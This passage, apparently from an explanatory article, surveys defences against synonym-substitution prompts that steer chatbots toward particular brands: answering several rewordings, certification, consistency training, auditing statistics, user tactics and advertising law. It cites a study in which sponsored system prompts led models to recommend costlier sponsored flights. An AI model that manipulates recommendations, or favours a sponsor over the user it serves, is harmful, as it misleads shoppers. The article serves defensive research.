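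Some defences assess advice instead of wording. In *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026), malicious suggestions lowered the success rate of AI agents by an average of 40.6 percentage points. The agents recovered much of that loss when added software estimated the value of each suggestion before they acted on it. Synonym substitution adds no suggestion to the prompt, so this software would have nothing to assess.

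### Answering several rewordings

A chatbot can also rewrite the prompt several ways, answer every version and combine the answers. The attack depends on exact words, so this weakens its effect.

Suppose a perturbed prompt has a mention rate of 80% for Samsung, while neutral rewordings average 35%. The system writes four rewordings, answers all five prompts and shows the user one answer at random. Samsung's mention rate is then

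$$\frac{80 + 4 \times 35}{5} = 44\%$$

The attacker's gain falls from 45 percentage points to nine. With nine rewordings, the rate would be 39.5%. It would be 35% if the system discarded the supplied prompt and answered only the rewordings.

The system could instead hold a vote and recommend a brand only if at least three of the five answers mention it. If each rewording has a mention rate of 35%, Samsung passes the vote 37.5% of the time, compared with 23.5% if the supplied prompt also had a rate of 35%. The attacker therefore still gains 14 points with voting, more than with choosing at random. Voting also favours leading brands when there is no attack, because a brand with a 60% mention rate would pass 68% of the time.

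*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested averaging on models that score how well a sequence of actions carries out a written instruction. Averaging the scores over five rewordings of the instruction made them more stable and more accurate. But numerical scores are easier to average than shopping advice, and nobody had chosen the original wordings to mislead the models.

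Generating five answers takes about five times as much computation as generating one, and the system also has to write the rewordings. Sadrieh (2026) points out in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* that this extra work is repeated for every prompt and that the underlying model remains as sensitive to wording as before.

A more serious weakness is that the rewordings may keep the attacker's words. If two of the four rewordings keep "premier" and so still have the 80% mention rate, the overall rate is 62%. The system could require every adjective to be replaced, but the model that writes the rewordings may add such words itself, as ChatGPT did in some of the base prompts that Lin and colleagues used.

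Instead of rewording prompts at random, the chatbot could replace every word in a synonym group with one standard word. If it used the same dictionary as the attacker, all 6,144 versions of the longest-searched prompt would become identical, and the attacker would gain nothing by choosing among them. But the attacker could use words missing from the chatbot's dictionary, and the standard word might help a brand. For example, replacing every "ultimate" with "premier" could help Shell across all users' prompts.

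Large dictionaries also merge words that shouldn't go together. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) tried linking each word in a vocabulary of 50,000 to its near neighbours, then to the neighbours of those neighbours, and so on. This put 19,122 words into a single group, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Guarantees for text classifiers

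Jia and colleagues adopted a different defence, which can prove that no permitted combination of substitutes will change a classifier's label. A program couldn't establish this by trying them all, because the median IMDB film review had $10^{31}$ permitted versions. The team used interval bound propagation, which works with ranges of numbers:

1. A classifier represents each word as a list of numbers. For each position in the list, the program finds the lowest and highest values among the original word and its permitted substitutes.
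2. It passes these ranges through the classifier, working out the lowest and highest possible result of each calculation.
3. If the correct label still wins in the worst case, the program certifies the review.

For example, suppose a classifier labels a review positive when $2a - b$ is above zero. If the permitted substitutes allow $a$ to range from 1 to 1.5 and $b$ from 0.2 to 0.6, the lowest possible score is $2 \times 1 - 0.6 = 1.4$. The program has therefore proved, without testing any substitutions, that no permitted substitution can change the label to negative.

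The calculated ranges may be wider than the real ones, so the program can fail to certify a safe review. Jia and colleagues reduced this problem by training the classifier to do well in the calculated worst case. Their best model was certifiably correct on 74.2% of 1,000 IMDB reviews. An ordinary model of the same design was correct on 7.9% after an attack with a genetic algorithm, and adding random substitutions to its training data raised this to 35.2%. The certified model's accuracy on unaltered reviews was lower, at 81% compared with 89%.

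The guarantee covers only the substitutes on the list, which Jia and colleagues adapted from Alzantot and colleagues' lists. It does not cover changes in word order. According to *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), the method also produced no usable guarantee for BERT, a larger model, because the ranges grow exponentially with the number of layers. That paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews.

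A chatbot's recommendation has no correct label to protect. A useful guarantee would have to limit how far synonyms could move a brand's mention rate across all possible replies, and small changes accumulate as the model writes. Suppose a certificate promised that no permitted synonym could change any token's probability by more than a factor of 1.05. The probability of a particular 64-token reply could still change by a factor of up to

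$$1.05^{64} \approx 23$$

Jia and colleagues left open whether their method could give useful limits even for machine translation, where the range of acceptable answers is much narrower.

### Training models to answer consistently

Developers can instead train a model to respond the same way to different wordings, which adds no computation when users ask questions. One method, described in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), trains the model to give related prompts the same answer it gave to a clean prompt. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) applied this approach to jailbreaks and to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

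For those problems, the clean prompt shows how the model should behave, but with televisions it isn't clear which wording is clean. If the developer happened to choose a prompt that favours Samsung, training would spread that preference to every other wording. An attacker could no longer exploit synonyms, but Samsung would still get the extra mentions.

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, avoids having to choose a clean prompt. Their method trains models that look up documents before they answer. The model writes $g$ answers to each of $n$ paraphrases, and each answer $o_{ij}$ earns a reward equal to its average similarity to the answers for the other paraphrases:

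$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u \ne i}\sum_{m=1}^{g} \mathrm{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

The calculation doesn't require a correct answer, so it also works for open-ended questions. On one set of these, a Llama 3.1 model without this training scored 62.8 out of 100 for consistency, as rated by another model. The score rose to 74.2 when every paraphrase came with the same documents, so differences in the search results caused only part of the inconsistency. The training made answers more consistent without reducing accuracy.

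However, the method measures similarity mainly by counting shared words and short phrases. Two 50-word recommendations that differed only in whether they named Samsung or LG would count as almost identical. To resist a synonym attack, the reward would have to give brand names much more weight, or directly penalise differences in how often they are mentioned.

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, also use a measure that could miss a change of brand. They trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about jobs and investments, each worded once for a man and once for a woman. The training rewarded answers with similar entropy, a measure of how varied the symbols in a text are. Replacing one brand with another would hardly change the entropy. Before this training, the average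 differences between the model's answers for men and women were not statistically significant, which left little room to show an improvement.

Other training methods focus on questions with known answers. *RoParQ* (2025) trains models to paraphrase a multiple-choice question and check that their answer stays the same. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) trains against the worst-case rewording, which is closer to what an attacker would look for. It reports better average performance across paraphrases.

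Sadrieh's master's thesis examines why training on many wordings doesn't solve the problem. Each wording produces slightly different changes to the model's parameters. For 57% of the parameters, at least two wordings produced changes in opposite directions, and averaging them cancelled about a fifth of the total change. One of Sadrieh's methods finds the direction of change that most wordings share for each parameter and ignores changes in the other direction. On models where training could change every parameter, Sadrieh's methods nearly halved the variance between wordings on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy.

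Halving the variance is a substantial improvement, but it reduces the typical swing by only about 30%. Sadrieh also found that the best wording for one example was rarely the best for all of them. A developer would therefore need to test individual shopping prompts rather than rely on an average.

### Auditing prompt providers

Lin and colleagues call for regular audits of prompt providers. An auditor might start by having a language model read responses and flag the manipulative ones. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) tested how well this works. They used two small models to produce responses to 4,000 prompts in ten categories, including commercial and political manipulation. Half contained an obvious hidden intention, such as promoting a product.

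GPT-4.1 missed 12% of the manipulative responses and wrongly flagged 10% of the others when its instructions described the type of manipulation. When the instructions mentioned only manipulation in general, it missed 20% and wrongly flagged 19%. The newer GPT-5.4 missed 27% under the general instructions, and o3, a reasoning model, missed 52%.

False alarms matter more when manipulation is rare. If a share $\pi$ of responses is manipulative, the probability that a flagged response really is manipulative is

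$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR} \times \pi}{\text{TPR} \times \pi + \text{FPR} \times (1-\pi)}$$

In GPT-4.1's better results, the judge catches 88% of manipulative responses (the true positive rate, or TPR) and flags 10% of innocent ones (the false positive rate, or FPR). If 1% of responses are manipulative, roughly 11 of every 12 flags are false alarms, a precision of about 8%.

Even a perfect judge couldn't detect a synonym attack from single responses, because the base prompt can produce the same ones. An auditor therefore has to compare mention rates for the supplied prompt and for neutral rewordings. To compare two prompts with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of responses needed for each is approximately

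$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

The two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. An auditor who checks 1,000 honest prompts at that 5% risk should expect about 50 false alarms. The last column uses a stricter threshold, which keeps the risk of any false alarm across all 1,000 prompts to about 5%.

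| Gain | Mention rates | Responses per prompt, one comparison | Responses per prompt, 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 30% → 32% | about 8,400 | about 25,600 |
| 30 points | 30% → 60% | about 40 | about 120 |

The cost is manageable. For a 40-token prompt and 64-token responses, one comparison able to detect the two-point gain would cost about 32 cents at the Mistral prices that Lin and colleagues used, and about 100 dollars at the highest prices they listed. Detecting the 30-point gain at those highest prices would cost about 50 cents.

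Even with unlimited responses, a gain of two points wouldn't show that anyone had manipulated a prompt, because neutral rewordings vary by more than that. An auditor should compare the supplied prompt with many neutral rewordings, perhaps 20. If nobody manipulated the supplied prompt, it will have the highest mention rate of the 21 about 5% of the time.

The rewordings must preserve the user's requirements. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* reports that describing a shopper's needs could bring in brands that a model had left out, so adding or removing a requirement would spoil the comparison. Auditors should also report results for synonyms separately from those for other rewordings. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), rewordings as a whole lowered a Llama 3 model's score on a test of social bias by only 0.12%, while synonym substitution lowered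 it by 1.6%.

Auditors could detect smaller effects by looking for a pattern across one provider's prompts. If they suspect that a library favours one advertiser, they could test 20 of its prompts about that advertiser's products. If the wording was not chosen to favour the advertiser, each prompt has about an even chance of scoring above the median of its neutral rewordings, and the chance of at least 15 of the 20 doing so is only about 2%. The auditors would have to name the advertiser before looking at the results, because otherwise they could find a suspicious pattern for some company by chance.

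Public prompt libraries are the easiest to audit. A rewriting service shows its prompts only to the people who submit drafts, so auditors would have to submit their own, and a dishonest service might treat suspected test accounts differently. Auditors should also run the prompts on the chatbots people use, since a perturbed prompt may steer one model but not another.

### What users can do

The simplest protection is to rewrite the request in plain words without looking at the supplied version. This removes the attacker's synonyms, provided the user doesn't repeat them from memory. Being specific also helps. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) analysed 132,000 prompt variants and found that specialist terms and explicit instructions were associated with less variable output. An adjective would probably have less influence on the answer if the user asked for a 65-inch television for a bright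 room, with a price limit, than if they asked for the "ultimate" television, although nobody has tested this.

A suspicious user could run the supplied prompt and a plain version five times each, in new conversations. For the television prompts on Gemma, at least four of the five answers would name Samsung in about 81% of such checks with the perturbed prompt and 4% with the base prompt. This check would not detect manipulation in a prompt with an average effect.

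Users can also ask the chatbot to compare the options before it chooses one. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tested this on 12 models with sponsored system prompts. The system prompt told each model to act as a booking assistant for a site that had sponsorship deals with three airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between a sponsored flight at 1,200 to 1,500 dollars and a rival at 500 to 700 dollars with a similar schedule. The researchers then added one of four short requests to the user's message, none longer than 30 tokens:

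| Added request | Recommended the sponsored flight, ten open-weight models | Recommended the sponsored flight, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral comparison table, then pick the cheapest acceptable flight | 1.0% | 0.0% |

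The table request nearly eliminated the effect. The main exception was IBM's Granite 4.0 Micro, which still recommended the sponsored flight 8% of the time. For comparison, instructing GPT-4o in the system prompt to act only in the customer's interest reduced its rate from 45% to 26%. But the table request also included an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, which worked almost as well without a table, so the table itself may have contributed little.

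Maier and colleagues didn't test the requests against synonyms. Their prompt already contained both flights, so a complete table had to include the cheaper one. When a user asks for a table of televisions without naming brands, a synonym could affect which ones the model lists. The table would probably still include several competitors, and a clear criterion such as price would help the user choose among them. The target brand might even be mentioned more often but have less influence on the purchase.

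### Warnings and labels

Lin and colleagues compare using a stranger's prompt to running code copied from the internet. They suggest that chatbots and prompt libraries warn people about prompts from untrusted sources. They also propose broader public education and labels, similar to nutrition labels, that would summarise a chatbot's abilities and weaknesses for people before they use it.

A chatbot usually can't identify who wrote a pasted prompt, although it can detect when a web link has filled in the prompt. If it showed a warning for every pasted prompt, people would probably learn to ignore the warnings. Lin and colleagues accept that an attack this hard to detect may require more intrusive warnings than usual.

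Warnings may also have little effect on what people buy. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels only slightly reduced the share of people who chose a promoted book, even though the labels marked particular books. Users warned about a prompt wouldn't know which brand to suspect unless the provider disclosed who had paid for the wording.

### Advertising law and the EU AI Act

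Existing advertising law might require disclosure when a company pays to influence a prompt's wording. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against advertising that misleads people by looking like impartial content. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans paid promotion in editorial content unless the publisher makes the payment clear. If a television maker paid a prompt library to write prompts that favour its brand, a regulator could argue that both had hidden an advertisement.

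The provider could reply that its prompt doesn't mention the brand and that the recommendation came from the chatbot. No court appears to have ruled on this point. A company that posted prompts favouring its own products would have no payment to disclose, though rules against hiding commercial intent might still apply. Consumer law generally wouldn't apply to a government that used synonyms to make a chatbot name a rival country as the worst polluter.

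The EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Steering somebody towards a different but decent television would rarely meet that condition, while bad financial or medical advice might. A fixed list of prompts is probably not an AI system, so the ban would apply more easily to an automated rewriting service than to a prompt library.

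Srivastav and colleagues argue that bans on manipulative AI assume a reliable way of detecting manipulation, which doesn't yet exist. A regulator that could demand contracts, payment records and the logs of the provider's synonym search would have a much better chance than an outside auditor of proving the intent behind a synonym attack.
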